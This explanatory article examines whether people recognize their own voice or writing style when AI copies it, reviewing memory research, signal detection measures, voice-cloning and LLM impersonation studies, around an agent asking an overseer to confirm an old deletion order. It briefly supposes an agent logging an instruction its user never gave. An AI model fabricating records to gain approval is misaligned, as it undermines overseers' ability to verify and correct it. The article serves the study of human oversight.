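# Can People Recognize Their Own Voice or Writing When an AI Imitates Them?

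## What it takes to recognize something as your own

Self-recognition is the judgment that a voice, a text or a record is one's own. People usually make it without noticing, when they hear a voicemail they left or open an old email. AI systems have made it harder because they can copy a person's voice from seconds of speech and, less reliably, a person's writing style from samples. The judgment also matters more now that people hand work to agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks with many steps, because an agent may act today on a message from weeks ago.

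Suppose an AI agent looks after a small company's servers, and an overseer instructs it and approves what it does. The agent shows the overseer a message dated three weeks earlier that reads "delete the old backups" and asks whether the overseer sent it. The overseer looks at the four words and answers yes.

The overseer might say yes because the message, with its lower case and missing greeting, resembles their own writing. They might also remember typing the order after a warning about disk space. Or they might infer that they sent it because old backups do need clearing out and the message is logged under their name. They could make this inference without any memory of the event. All three may feel like recognition to the overseer, and a log that stores only the word "yes" doesn't show which one led to the answer.

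Resemblance, memory and inference fail in different circumstances. A voice clone (synthetic speech generated to sound like a particular person) or a style imitation (text a language model writes to resemble a particular person's writing) reproduces the features that resemblance depends on. Memory weakens over three weeks even if nobody tampers with anything. Inference goes wrong when someone has changed the record or an agent has logged an instruction its user never gave, because the overseer is then drawing conclusions from a false record. Resemblance is of little use in the backup case anyway, because four plain words carry almost no style.

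### Remembering the words and remembering where they came from

Psychologists distinguish item memory, which concerns whether a person has met something before, from source memory, which concerns where, when or how they met it. Source memory is harder, as *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* notes, and it gets worse when the possible sources are alike. The overseer may recognize the phrase "delete the old backups" and still not know who gave the order, because a colleague may have said it in a meeting or the agent may have proposed it.

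The dominant theory of how people settle such questions is the source monitoring framework, which Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993) set out in *Source Monitoring*, a review of the memory literature. It assumes that memories carry no label of their origin. According to Johnson and Mitchell's encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring*, a person stores some of an event's features: sights and sounds, the place, and the feelings and thoughts of the moment. When some of those features later come back, the person compares them with what they expect of memories from different sources. Memories of real events tend to include more detail of perception, time and place, while memories of imagined events tend to include more trace of the mental effort of imagining. The two kinds overlap, though, and some dreams are more vivid than some waking events. The same process therefore produces both correct and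 mistaken attributions, and a person may not notice anything wrong when they make a mistake.

Most of these attributions are quick, but people can also check them more slowly by retrieving further information and reasoning about it. In one of Johnson and Mitchell's examples, someone vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, then recalls that Frank was out of town that day. People tend to make this extra effort when a mistake would be serious. Divided attention and time pressure make errors more likely, so there is some reason for concern about an overseer who approves requests between other tasks.

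A related distinction is between recollection and familiarity. Recollection brings back details of a particular event, while familiarity is a sense of having met something before without such details, as when someone recognizes a face but can't recall the person's name or how they met. Yonelinas, Ramey and Riddell (2022), in *Recognition Memory*, argue that these are two separate processes. They cite conditions that affect one kind of judgment more than the other as evidence against a rival account, which treats recollection as just strong familiarity. A tight deadline harms people's ability to say in which list or place they saw an item more than their ability to say that they saw it. Over short delays, however, recognition of the item fades faster than memory for its list or place. If the deadline effect carries over from laboratory lists to message logs, an overseer who answers within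 a second or two is relying largely on familiarity.

People can correctly identify the source of a memory without recollecting the event in detail. In *The role of recollection and partial information in source monitoring*, Hicks, Marsh and Ritschel had people judge the source of an item and then report whether they remembered details of the event or simply knew. Many of the correct source judgments came with "know" answers. So an overseer who cannot describe the moment of sending a message may still be right about having sent it, and their lack of detail is weak evidence against their claim.

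When people remember too little detail to tell whether something is theirs, they rely on cues that an imitation can also supply. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) review research in which people treat a text that is easy to process as one they produced. Language models write fluent text, so the researchers suspect that working with them may create especially convincing illusions of authorship. This prediction comes from theory and is separate from their own experiment on remembering work done with a chatbot.

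People also infer a source from what is plausible. In an example from *Source memory for advertisements*, someone decides that they must have read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the newspaper's politics. Such inferences work well only when the world matches expectations. Inference can also change what people believe they heard. Johnson and Mitchell describe a study from the 1970s in which people heard that a man dropped a delicate glass pitcher and often remembered hearing that he broke it. An overseer who once wrote "we are running out of disk space" could similarly come to remember ordering the deletion of files, since the gap between a complaint and an order is about as small as the gap between dropping and breaking. Nobody has run the pitcher experiment on agent logs, however.

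Time makes all this worse. *Witnesses' failure to detect covert manipulations in their written statements* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2017) uses the same framework to explain that the cues people use to tell what they originally reported from what someone inserted later fade. Participants missed far more changes to their own statements after a month than after two days, and three weeks is uncomfortably close to a month.

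### Hits, false alarms and d′

Experiments on recognition need at least two numbers. The hit rate is the share of a person's own items that they correctly accept as theirs. The false-alarm rate is the share of other items that they wrongly accept as theirs. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) shows why the hit rate is not enough by itself. Someone who studies 25 faces, sees the same 25 again, and says "yes" to every one may have an excellent memory, or may remember nothing and say yes to everything. Only a test that includes new faces can distinguish these two possibilities, and Wixted calls leaving out new faces a surprisingly common mistake.

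A high hit rate, the share of their own messages that people accept, doesn't by itself show that they can recognize those messages. Two imaginary overseers each review 200 messages, 100 they sent and 100 a forger wrote. The first accepts 95 of the genuine messages and 90 of the forgeries. The second accepts 80 of the genuine messages and 10 of the forgeries. The first has the higher hit rate, 95% against 80%, but accepts nearly everything, so their acceptance is little evidence that a message is genuine.

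Signal detection theory puts this into a formula. It supposes that every item produces some strength of evidence, here a feeling of "mine", and that genuine items produce more of it on average, with a good deal of overlap. A person says yes whenever the feeling passes a threshold of their own choosing. The standard measure of how well they discriminate is

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations above or below the middle of a normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The result is the distance between the average genuine item and the average false one, in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means that the person cannot tell them apart. For the first overseer d′ is 1.64 − 1.28, or 0.36. For the second it is 0.84 − (−1.28), or 2.12.

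The threshold for saying yes is separate from the ability to discriminate, and researchers call its effect response bias. A lenient threshold raises both hits and false alarms. Wixted compares a person with 84% hits and 16% false alarms to another with 98% hits and 50% false alarms. The first gets 84% of all answers right and the second only 74%, yet both have a d′ of about 2, which means they discriminate equally well and the second is just readier to say yes. This matters for overseers because response bias and poor discrimination need different remedies. Instructions to be careful may move a threshold, but they do not by themselves make forgeries easier to detect.

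d′ has its own weakness. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain that it is independent of bias only if the evidence from genuine and false items follows two normal curves of equal spread, and that a plain yes/no test cannot check this. In memory for studied items the spreads generally turn out to be unequal, according to Yonelinas and colleagues. They recommend asking people how confident they are and plotting hits against false alarms at each level of confidence. Another way round the problem is to show a genuine item beside a false one and ask which is real. That gives a cleaner measurement of a somewhat different task, since an overseer normally sees one message with nothing to compare it to.

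### Three questions about the same recording

A d′ measures how well someone tells one class of things from another, and studies of AI copies do not all use the same classes. In some, participants judge whether an item is AI-made. In others, they judge whether it is in their own or another person's voice or style. An overseer instead has to judge whether they actually said it.

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested two of these questions on separate groups of listeners. They cloned the voices of 220 speakers whom the listeners did not know, so their results bear on self-recognition only indirectly. One group heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking, without being warned that some voices might be synthetic. The median listener answered "same" for 83% of pairs that matched a real clip with a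 clone of the same speaker, and for 11% of pairs of real clips from different but similar-sounding people. The other group heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They correctly labelled 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, a d′ of roughly 0.7 if the averages are treated as one listener's scores. Listeners thus mostly accepted the clones as the right person, but those asked to identify AI voices could do so slightly better than chance.

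Neither result concerns whether the speakers had said the words. They had, because the researchers made the clones repeat transcripts of the speakers' own recordings. A speaker who heard one of those clips could truthfully say both "those are my words" and "I never made that recording". Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) likewise tested whether listeners could tell human voices from AI-generated ones in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, whereas *VoiceMorph* (2025) concerns how far software can alter a voice before its owner stops recognizing it.

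The answers can combine in almost any way, as some variations on the backup case show.

| What the overseer hears or reads | AI-made? | My voice or style? | Did I say this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recording of the overseer giving the order | No | Yes | Yes |
| A perfect clone giving an order the overseer never gave | Yes | Yes | No |
| A real recording of "don't delete the old backups" with "don't" cut out | No | Yes | No |
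| An order that a chatbot drafted and the overseer sent | Yes | Perhaps not | Yes |

Someone who hears the perfect clone and says "that is my voice" has made no perceptual error. The mistake comes if they or the agent then treat the remark as confirming the order. A detector of AI-made content would flag the clone, but it would also flag the chatbot's draft, which the overseer did send. It would have no basis for flagging the recording with the missing word.

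### How the copies are made

A voice is easy to separate from a person's words because a cloning system takes a sample of the person speaking and any text as separate inputs. The system may turn the sample into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes what the voice sounds like. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (2026) describes one with 192 numbers. Or the system may use the sample more directly, as a prompt whose voice the new speech continues. *Confucius4-TTS* (2026) notes that a prompt paired with its transcript retains fine detail of timbre, rhythm and style. In a third approach, developers fine-tune the model by training it further on recordings of the one speaker. The sample can be short. *Alania-2* (2026), a Turkish system, accepts 3 to 30 seconds. In its developers' tests, an automatic similarity score rose from 0.56 with 5 seconds of reference speech to between 0.64 and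 0.67 with 20 to 30 seconds. At 60 seconds, the instant clone broke down and garbled its text. Noise in the sample also made the model skip words.

Imitating someone's writing style works much like cloning their voice. Someone gives a language model a few of the person's emails, or a description of their writing habits, and asks for a new message in the same style. They can also fine-tune the model on a larger collection of the person's writing. The model picks up features such as sentence length, favourite words, punctuation, and ways of opening and signing off. It has less to go on than a voice cloner does, because a few lines of business email contain much less information about the writer than a few seconds of speech contain about the speaker. The person who later has to decide whether the message is theirs also has less to go on.

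## Recognizing your own voice, recorded and cloned

Judging how well people recognize a clone of their own voice requires knowing how well they recognize a genuine recording. They do worse than one might expect when the recording is very short, partly because they don't normally hear their own voices the way a microphone picks them up.

### Air, bone and the recorded voice

People hear their own voices through the air, as other listeners do, and also through the bones of the skull. Bone carries low frequencies better than high ones, so their voices sound deeper to them than to others. They also feel the vibration. A microphone picks up only the airborne sound, so people find recordings of their own voices strange. "The voice in my head sounds deeper," one participant in *VoiceMorph* told the interviewer.

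Orepic, Kannape and colleagues (2023), in *Bone conduction facilitates self-other voice discrimination*, tried restoring the bone-conducted sound that recordings lack. They recorded people saying "ah", extracted the steadiest half-second, and used software to blend it with another person's "ah" in six proportions, from 15% to 85% the participant's own voice. Participants heard the blends either through the air or through a headset that vibrates the skull, and said whether each one sounded more like themselves or like someone else.

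In the first study, 16 people were better at telling their own voice from a stranger's when they listened over the bone-conduction headset. The advantage disappeared when they had first heard a plain recording of themselves. A second group of 16 did the same task with an acquaintance's voice in place of their own, and the headset made no difference. The third study repeated both tasks with 52 new people, who each brought a friend of the same gender, and found the same pattern. The headset also helped these participants tell their own voice from their friend's.

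The researchers conclude that felt vibration matters as well as the deeper sound. If only the deeper sound mattered, they argue, the headset should have made friends' voices harder to recognize, since nobody is used to hearing friends that way. The inference is reasonable, but it relies on the absence of an effect.

The third study ended with a test that used unblended voices. Participants heard half-second clips of themselves, the friend and a stranger, and pressed a button to say whether each voice was like their own. They said it was for 79% of their own clips, 17% of the friend's and 13% of the stranger's. If these averages were one listener's scores, d′ would be about 1.8 against the friend and 1.9 against the stranger. Nine of the 52 participants recognized fewer than half of their own clips. The bone headset didn't improve recognition in this test, so an overseer would probably gain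 little from wearing one.

People who often failed to recognize their own voice also tended to mistake the friend's for it (a correlation of 0.67), but there was no reliable link with mistaking the stranger's voice for their own. Some participants apparently swapped the two familiar voices. Orepic and colleagues found no sign that this depended on how similar the voices were.

A half-second vowel is a hard test, however, because it has no words, rhythm or intonation. People do much better with real speech. In a pilot for an experiment described below, ten women heard a single word twice, once in their own recorded voice and once in a stranger's, and picked out their own every time. Kirk and Cunningham (2024), in *Listen to yourself! Prioritization of self‐associated and own voice cues*, had 90 people learn which of three voices went with the labels "you", "friend" and "stranger". One of the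 voices was the participant's own, and people responded to it faster and more accurately than to the others, even when its label was "friend" or "stranger". In most of the earlier studies that Orepic and colleagues review, people were slower and less accurate with their own voice than with others, but the tasks differ enough that both findings may be right.

A clone doesn't have to sound as strange to its owner as a recording does. *CyberSelf* (2026), a virtual reality system for emotional support, gives users a double that speaks in their own voice. Its designers model the voice a person hears while speaking as

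S_self = γ·S_air + (1 − γ)·S_bone

where S_air is the ordinary recording, S_bone is an estimate of the sound that travels through the skull, and γ sets the balance between them. They clone the mixture rather than the raw recording. In principle, such a clone could seem more like "me" to its owner than a genuine recording would. In practice it may be hard to get right, because earlier attempts to filter recordings into sounding natural to their speakers gave contradictory results, with different studies favouring different filters.

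### Hearing yourself say something you didn't say

All these tests concern whose voice it is, not whether that person said the words. One experiment separated the two questions while participants were speaking.

In *Speakers' acceptance of Real-Time Speech Exchange indicates that we use auditory feedback*, Lind, Hall and colleagues (2014) gave 78 Swedish speakers a Stroop test, in which people name the ink colour of a colour word. Participants wore a headset that blocked most outside sound and played their own voice back to them slightly louder than normal. During the test, the experimenter secretly recorded them saying "grå" (grey) and "grön" (green). On four of the 250 trials, a voice trigger replaced the word they were saying with a recording of the other one, so a participant who said "grey" heard their own voice say "green". The question "What did you say?" then appeared on the screen.

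When the swap came within 5 to 20 milliseconds of the spoken word, participants noticed it 32% of the time. This is a generous count, since it includes vague confusion and reports made only after the experimenter had explained the trick. Inattention can't explain the missed swaps, because after ordinary trials people correctly repeated what they had said 99.4% of the time.

Participants accepted the inserted word as their own in 77 of the 91 unnoticed swaps (85%), whether or not the swap was well timed. In 35 of these cases they reported the word they had heard. In 15 they corrected themselves, with remarks such as "I mean grey". In the other 27 they reported the word they had actually said, but explained in an interview afterwards that they had been correcting a mistake. Those 27 cases rely on what people recalled after the test. Excluding them lowers the share to 55%, which is still high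 given that people had spoken the original word only about a second earlier.

The inserted word was always the one written on the screen. Saying the written word instead of the ink colour is the classic error in a Stroop test, so participants had good reason to think they had slipped. The two Swedish words also sound alike. Lind and colleagues agree that an absurd insertion would have failed, and give the example of someone naming a picture of a cat and hearing "mat".

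Meekings and colleagues published a critique in 2015. When they included the trials that the original analysis had left out, they found that participants had detected 73% of the swaps. They also objected that the played-back voice differed from what people normally hear when they speak, and that the Stroop test makes unusual demands on attention. The experimenters replied the same year that they had dropped every trial after a person's first detection because by then the person was looking for swaps. They had concentrated on well-timed swaps because neither theory predicts that people would accept a badly timed one. They argued that better simulation of bone conduction would only have made the swaps more convincing, and that the Stroop test makes self-monitoring easier than conversation does because there is a right answer on the screen.

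The objection to the exclusions has some force. Someone who never notices contributes up to four trials, while someone who notices at once contributes only one, which lowers the detection rate. The critics' figure is biased upward because it includes people who already knew about the trick. The reply also reports results for the first swap alone, which avoids both problems. Participants noticed that swap 38% of the time, even though half of those swaps were badly timed.

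The participants in this experiment correctly recognized their own voice in the recording, but were wrong about whether they had said the word. They inferred the answer from what they heard and what seemed likely. The same laboratory is known for its work on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that a choice shown as their own isn't the one they made. An overseer listening to an old message has less evidence than these speakers, who had just moved their mouths to form a different word.

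People will even partly accept a stranger's voice as their own if they hear it while they are speaking. Zheng, MacDonald and colleagues (2011), in *Perceiving a Stranger's Voice as Being One's Own*, named this the "rubber voice" illusion, after a well-known trick that makes people feel a rubber hand is theirs. They asked women to say "day" or "too" repeatedly while headphones played a stranger saying the same word at the same time. On average, the 62 women in the analysis disagreed that the voice was their own but agreed that it was a modified version of their own. Most also shifted their pitch, usually towards the stranger's. When the stranger said "page" or "test" instead for five trials, the feeling of ownership fell sharply, but the change in pitch remained.

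The ten women in the pilot mentioned earlier perfectly distinguished their own voice from the stranger's when they were only listening, so the illusion depends on speaking. It would matter for a live call in which software alters a person's voice as they talk, but it has little bearing on someone playing back a stored message.

### Your own voice, cloned

*VoiceMorph* comes closest to the situation of an overseer who hears a clone of themselves. Its researchers recorded 21 people aged 18 to 64, mostly young women from a university, reading two sentences from a standard passage about rainbows. That took about ten seconds. They cloned each voice with a commercial system from the company Cartesia, and also cloned a stranger of the same gender and age range with an American accent. They then mixed the two clones. If A is the list of 192 numbers that describes the participant's cloned voice and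 B is the list for the stranger's, the mixture is

C = (1 − α)A + αB

The voice ranges from a clone of the participant's at α = 0 to a clone of the stranger's at α = 1, and at α = 0.35 it is 35% of the way to the stranger's. The researchers raised α in steps of 0.01.

Between the recording and the test, participants watched a video full of other people's speech so that they couldn't rely on a fresh memory of how they had sounded. The consent form used the word "manipulated" instead of "cloned" to describe the voices. Each person then heard about 130 clips of their real recordings, the stranger's voice and the whole range of mixtures, in random order. After each clip, they had five seconds to rate how much the voice was their own, from 1 to 7.

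The paper labels the stranger's voice "Cloned" and the clone of the participant's voice "Morphed 0", so the labels are easy to misread.

| Label in the paper | What participants heard | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Their own real recording | 6.74 |
| Morphed 0 | A clone of their own voice | 4.36 |
| Morphed 100 | A clone of the stranger's voice | 1.48 |
| Cloned | The stranger's voice | 1.63 |

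People recognized their real recordings almost without hesitation. They placed their own clones slightly more than halfway from the stranger to themselves, close to the middle of the scale. Ratings declined gradually as the stranger's share of the mixture rose. The fitted curve crossed the midpoint of 4 when the mixture was 35.2% stranger (95% confidence interval, 31.4% to 38.1%).

The 35.2% threshold marks the point where "perhaps me" became "perhaps not me". The ratings don't support the conclusion that software can replace a third of someone's voice before they notice, because participants were already unsure about the clone with no stranger's voice mixed in, if the mean of 4.36 is a fair guide to where the curve began. Four of the 21 participants had no usable threshold.

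The average of 4.36 is imprecise because each person heard the pure clone only once, giving 21 ratings. Its confidence interval runs from 3.71 to 5.01, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. Some participants must have rated their clone well above the midpoint and others well below it.

The clones were also poor. Software that predicts how listeners would rate sound quality scored the pure clones at about 2.1 out of 5 and the voices at the stranger's end of the scale above 3. The researchers point out that predicted quality correlated only slightly with participants' ratings (−0.10). But quality rose with the stranger's share of the voice, so the correlation can't separate the two effects or show how people would have rated a better clone of themselves. The clones spoke faster too, taking around 8 seconds where the real recordings took 10, and several participants noticed.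 Three of them thought they heard a British accent.

Participants had other help that an overseer would lack. They had just read the passage aloud, and they kept hearing their real recordings among the clips. Several said in interviews that they relied on intonation or on which words the voice stressed. One explained, "There's some words I emphasize and some words that they emphasize on". This works best when listeners know how they read the same sentence. They can't make that comparison when a clone says a sentence they have never said.

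Two of the paper's secondary findings are weaker than its summary suggests. Older participants seemed to tolerate more of the stranger's voice, by about six percentage points per decade of age (p = .048), but the statistical model covered 17 people and wasn't significant overall (p = .131). The paper also concludes that people were slowest to judge clones of their own voices. They took 1.24 seconds on average, compared with 0.85 for their real recordings, but no difference between conditions remained significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

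The experiment therefore supports only the modest claim that people in 2025 could usually tell their real voice from a quick, low-quality clone when they could compare the two. The cloning model was from March 2025, and the researchers chose it partly because later versions didn't allow mixing. More recent clones could well score higher.

### Does knowing the voice help?

For *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, Rosi and colleagues (2025) recorded pairs of people who knew each other and cloned their voices. Forty-seven of these people rated clones and recordings of themselves and of their friend for trustworthiness, attractiveness, competence and dominance. Another 47 people, who knew neither voice, rated the same clips.

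Listeners who knew the voice rated the clones as less trustworthy, attractive and competent than the recordings, or at best equal to them. Strangers tended to prefer the clones. The researchers suggest that cloning systems smooth out accents and speaking styles towards an average that people generally like. Unlike strangers, friends and the speaker also notice what the smoothing removed. Consistent with this explanation, people who knew the voice rated a clone higher the closer they thought it was to the real speaker.

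These ratings measure impressions, and someone can dislike a clone of their own voice without doubting that it is theirs. Many people dislike real recordings of themselves, and the listeners in this study tended to prefer their friend's voice to their own. Still, the results suggest that people notice differences in a clone of their own voice that strangers don't, which fits the gap between recordings and clones in *VoiceMorph*.

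Knowing a voice doesn't always help people detect a clone of it, though. According to *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026), listeners who knew a university professor judged clones of the professor's voice correctly only 37% of the time. That result apparently comes from *Creation and Detection of German Voice Deepfakes* (2021), in which the experimenters had deliberately lowered the quality of the real clips to make them sound like everyday phone recordings. Poor sound quality, which is often a problem in voice messages, hides the fine detail that familiar listeners depend on.

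Other direct tests of people on their own cloned voices are hard to find. *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026) cites an experiment that gave an android robot its user's cloned voice, but the experiment was meant to make the robot more likable. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), a much larger study of how people judge voice identity, still describes the 21-person experiment as the closest earlier work.

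### How strangers judge clones

Studies that test people on strangers' voices are larger and use better clones, but they are only indirect evidence of how people would do with their own voices. Tang and Groh collected almost 125,000 judgments from 1,290 listeners, who heard pairs of clips and said whether the same person was speaking in both. The speakers were 100 public figures, but in 78% of trials the listener couldn't name the first speaker. The clones came from a newer model by the same company that made the system used in *VoiceMorph*.

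When one clip was a clone and the other was genuine speech from the person it copied, listeners answered "different people" 41% of the time. They also wrongly answered "different people" for about 31% of pairs in which both clips were real recordings of one speaker, made on different occasions, so cloning raised the rate by only about ten percentage points. For two real recordings of different people of similar background, they wrongly answered "same" 26% of the time.

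Tang and Groh's listeners were much less willing to match clones to real speakers than those of Barrington and colleagues, whose median listener accepted 83% of such pairs and every pair of real clips from one speaker. The recordings probably explain the difference. Barrington and colleagues used recordings of people answering prompts in a single web application, while Tang and Groh used clips from separate interviews and podcasts, where a person's voice varies with mood, microphone and company. An overseer's voice messages vary in the same way. Research reviewed by Tang and Groh found that familiarity with a speaker reduces this kind of error, so a voice's owner should do better here than a stranger.

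Telling whether a voice is real or AI-made is harder still. Most studies find accuracy between 60% and 80%, according to *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, but listeners do little better than guessing with some of the better clones. Lavan and colleagues made clones from about four minutes of speech per person. Fifty listeners judged 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices to be human. Their mean sensitivity to the difference (d′) was 0.10, which was not reliably different from zero. They did far better with synthetic voices that weren't copies of anyone, judging 41% of those to be human, compared with 81% of the real ones.

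Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, played the same clones and recordings to 172 young adults, once each. The listeners classified 54% correctly, with a d′ of 0.20. On a measure where 0.5 means confidence is unrelated to accuracy, they averaged 0.48 for voices and 0.59 for faces. If this also holds for people's own voices, asking overseers how sure they are that a recording is really them would reveal little about whether they are right.

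Listeners also had mistaken ideas about which cues reveal a clone. Those who said they had paid attention to inflection were more likely to call a voice real, but they were not more accurate. Those who said they had paid attention to breathing were slightly more accurate, which is odd because Lavan and colleagues had removed the breaths from these clips. This may be a chance result, since eight cues were tested.

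Barrington and colleagues found that people judged whether a voice was real more accurately when the clip was longer and when the speaker was talking freely instead of reading from a script. An order to an agent is likely to be short, which would probably make it harder to judge.

### Falling trust in real recordings

Better clones may also make people doubt genuine speech. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports on an online game in which players judged whether each clip was real or fake, then learned the answer. The game collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 players and used fakes from 138 speech systems. The paper compares these results with those from an earlier version of the game, described in *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* (Müller and Pizzi, 2021), which had 472 players and used much older fakes.

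Players in 2021 identified 72.9% of the fakes, and players in the new game identified almost as many, 71.2%. But the share of real clips that players accepted as real fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong call this a "skepticism shift" and say that people have become more distrustful of all speech, not worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech.

Judging by the study's own numbers, players seem to have become worse at telling real clips from fake, as well as more suspicious. If they had only become more suspicious, they would have called more clips fake across the board and so caught more of the fakes. Players with the same ability as those in 2021, but suspicious enough to accept only 64.1% of real clips, should have caught about 80% of fakes, but these players caught 71%. If the averages are treated as one listener's scores, sensitivity (d′) fell from about 1.21 to 0.92, as one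 would expect if the fakes had improved. Fakes from commercial systems, the kind an impostor could most easily buy, were the hardest to detect, and players caught 61% of them.

The fall also may not reflect a change in the public. The players chose to play a game about fakes. The real clips apparently came from different collections than in 2021, and some genuine recordings sound more natural than others. The interface and procedure did stay the same across the two versions, both of which Müller worked on. He is also affiliated with Resemble AI, a speech-synthesis company.

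Experiments by Lavan and colleagues offer another explanation. They used the same 40 real recordings in two separate tests. Listeners called 81% of them human when the other voices were generic synthetic ones, but only 62% when the others were clones. The researchers ran both tests on the same day, so a change in public opinion can't explain the difference. When a third group heard all three kinds of voice together, the figure was 72%. People seem to judge how real a voice is partly by the other voices they hear with it. A game full of good modern fakes would therefore make people less likely to accept real speech as human, even if they still trusted everyday recordings.

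Asking people to check recordings can itself make them suspicious. An overseer who has just heard several convincing clones, or has had training about them, may start to reject genuine messages. So far the evidence for this comes only from judgments of strangers' voices.

### Accepting a clone and disowning a recording

If the agent from the backup example plays the overseer a two-second voice message ordering the deletion, the overseer may accept a clone as their own voice or disown a genuine recording.

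People seldom disown a clear recording of several seconds for sounding wrong. The mean in *VoiceMorph* was 6.74 out of 7, although those participants had no reason to deny that a recording was theirs. The risk grows as the clip gets shorter, and with half a second of a single vowel, people missed their own voice about one time in five. The error rate for two seconds of words should fall somewhere between, probably closer to the rate for longer clips. But an overseer who doesn't remember giving an order, and who knows that clones exist, has another reason to disown a genuine message. So does one who regrets the order, and no perceptual test can show whether an overseer's doubt is sincere.

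The danger of accepting a clone is harder to estimate, partly because *VoiceMorph* asked participants to rate how much a voice was like their own, and a perfect clone would deserve a 7. A rating of 4.36 therefore shows mainly that the clones were imperfect, and is little evidence that people have a special ability to detect them. As cloning improves, honest ratings of clones should approach those of real recordings. At that point, a person's "yes, that's my voice" will no longer help establish whether a recording is real. This would happen sooner with ordinary voice messages, which are shorter and have poorer sound.

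A warning that a message may be fake could raise the overseer's threshold for accepting it as their own, so that they accept fewer fakes but disown more real messages. Which error is worse depends on the order. Wrongly accepting "delete the old backups" may destroy data permanently, while wrongly disowning it only wastes some disk space and means the order has to be repeated. With an order to stop a runaway process, wrongly disowning it is the worse error.

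An experiment could measure both errors directly by playing people real recordings and good clones of themselves, weeks after the recording session, and asking after each clip whether they had said it. The clones would speak both sentences the people had said and sentences they hadn't. None of the studies described here did this, and their results on voice likeness don't answer the same question.

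## Recognizing your own writing style when a model copies it

People hear their own voices differently from how others hear them, but their writing looks the same to them as to any reader. This should make an imitation of their style easier to spot than a clone of their voice. However, much of a person's style consists of small habits they have probably never noticed, so they may not notice when an imitation lacks them.

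### What style consists of and how software compares it

Some writing habits involve function words, the small words such as "the", "of" and "but" that hold sentences together. People use them at different rates, and the topic affects those rates less than it affects the rates of nouns and verbs. Other habits involve sentence rhythm, punctuation, spelling and contractions. People also differ in how they address each other, so one person may open with "Hi Sam" while another goes straight to the request.

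Researchers use two kinds of test to compare such habits. In authorship attribution they ask which of several candidates wrote a text, and in authorship verification they ask whether the same person wrote two texts. Many now use a style embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network produces for a text. Its developers train the network to give similar lists to texts by the same author. A program then calculates the cosine distance between two lists, a and b:

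distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of numbers in the same position in the two lists, and |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in a. A distance of 0 means the two lists have the same proportions.

This example uses three counts in place of the hundreds of numbers in a real embedding. Suppose an overseer's old emails contain 4 contractions, 1 dash and 2 exclamation marks per hundred words, or (4, 1, 2). The overseer's new email has (3, 1, 2), and a model's imitation has (2, 3, 1). For the new email, a · b is 12 + 1 + 4 = 17 and |a| |b| is about 17.15, so the distance is about 0.01. For the imitation, a · b is 8 + 3 + 2 = 13 and |a| |b| is again about 17.15, so the distance is about 0.24. A verification program accepts a text as the overseer's if the distance is below some threshold.

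Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, calculated a distance threshold for judging whether two texts are by the same person. They used Amazon reviews of about 700 words each by 2,144 people. With the best of six embedding models, two reviews by one person were 0.20 apart on average, and two by different people were 0.37 apart. A threshold of 0.265 separated the two groups best, but they still overlapped because some people's writing varies so much that their own reviews look like the work of different authors.

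The method's accuracy also depends on the kind of text. Abbas (2025), in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content*, gave an embedding model 500 words by a human author and two continuations, one by the same author and one by a language model. The embedding model matched the human continuation to the original text every time for podcast transcripts, but only 55% of the time for academic prose, where guessing would give 50%. Abbas used the embedding model that came last in Gupta and Ishihara's comparison, so a better one might do better on academic prose.

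### Imitation from a few samples

In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) asked six language models to imitate 400 ordinary writers of emails, blogs, news articles and forum posts. They gave each model five samples of a writer's work and a summary of another text by the same writer, and asked it to write that text in the writer's style. They had first checked their software on genuine texts, where it verified authorship correctly 88% to 91% of the time.

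The models came fairly close to the writers' styles in news and email but did poorly with blogs and forum posts. Adding more writing samples helped little, and a commercial AI detector still easily identified the results as machine-written. The better imitation of email is concerning because email is the genre most like an instruction to an agent. It may be due partly to the conventions of email, which make everyone's messages more alike. If so, writers would also have less of their own style to recognize in an imitated email.

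Gupta and Ishihara ran a similar test on six newer models, all available in January 2026. For each of 100 reviewers, they gave every model three of the person's reviews, about 2,100 words in all, and asked for a review of a different kind of product in that person's style. They counted an imitation as successful if it fell within the 0.265 threshold. Google's Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 2.5% and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5%. Two OpenAI models and one from DeepSeek never succeeded. Except for Gemini's, the imitations were on average at least as far from the target reviewer's writing as one reviewer's writing is from another's, which suggests that the models wrote mostly in a style of their own.

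Much of Gemini's success came from copying. With the simpler of two prompts, its reviews contained 743 sentences taken word for word from the samples. The researchers found only 58 repeated sentences when they compared the reviewers' own texts with each other. In one case, Gemini took a reviewer's sentence, "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and replaced "fitbit" with "the developers". A more detailed prompt that forbade copying hardly changed the total.

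Gupta and Ishihara reasonably treat this as text reuse rather than imitation of style. For self-recognition, though, reused sentences could be more misleading than imitated style. A writer who sees their own old sentence in a new message may remember writing it and wrongly conclude that they wrote the message. This again reflects the difference between item memory and source memory, although nobody seems to have tested it with imitations of this kind.

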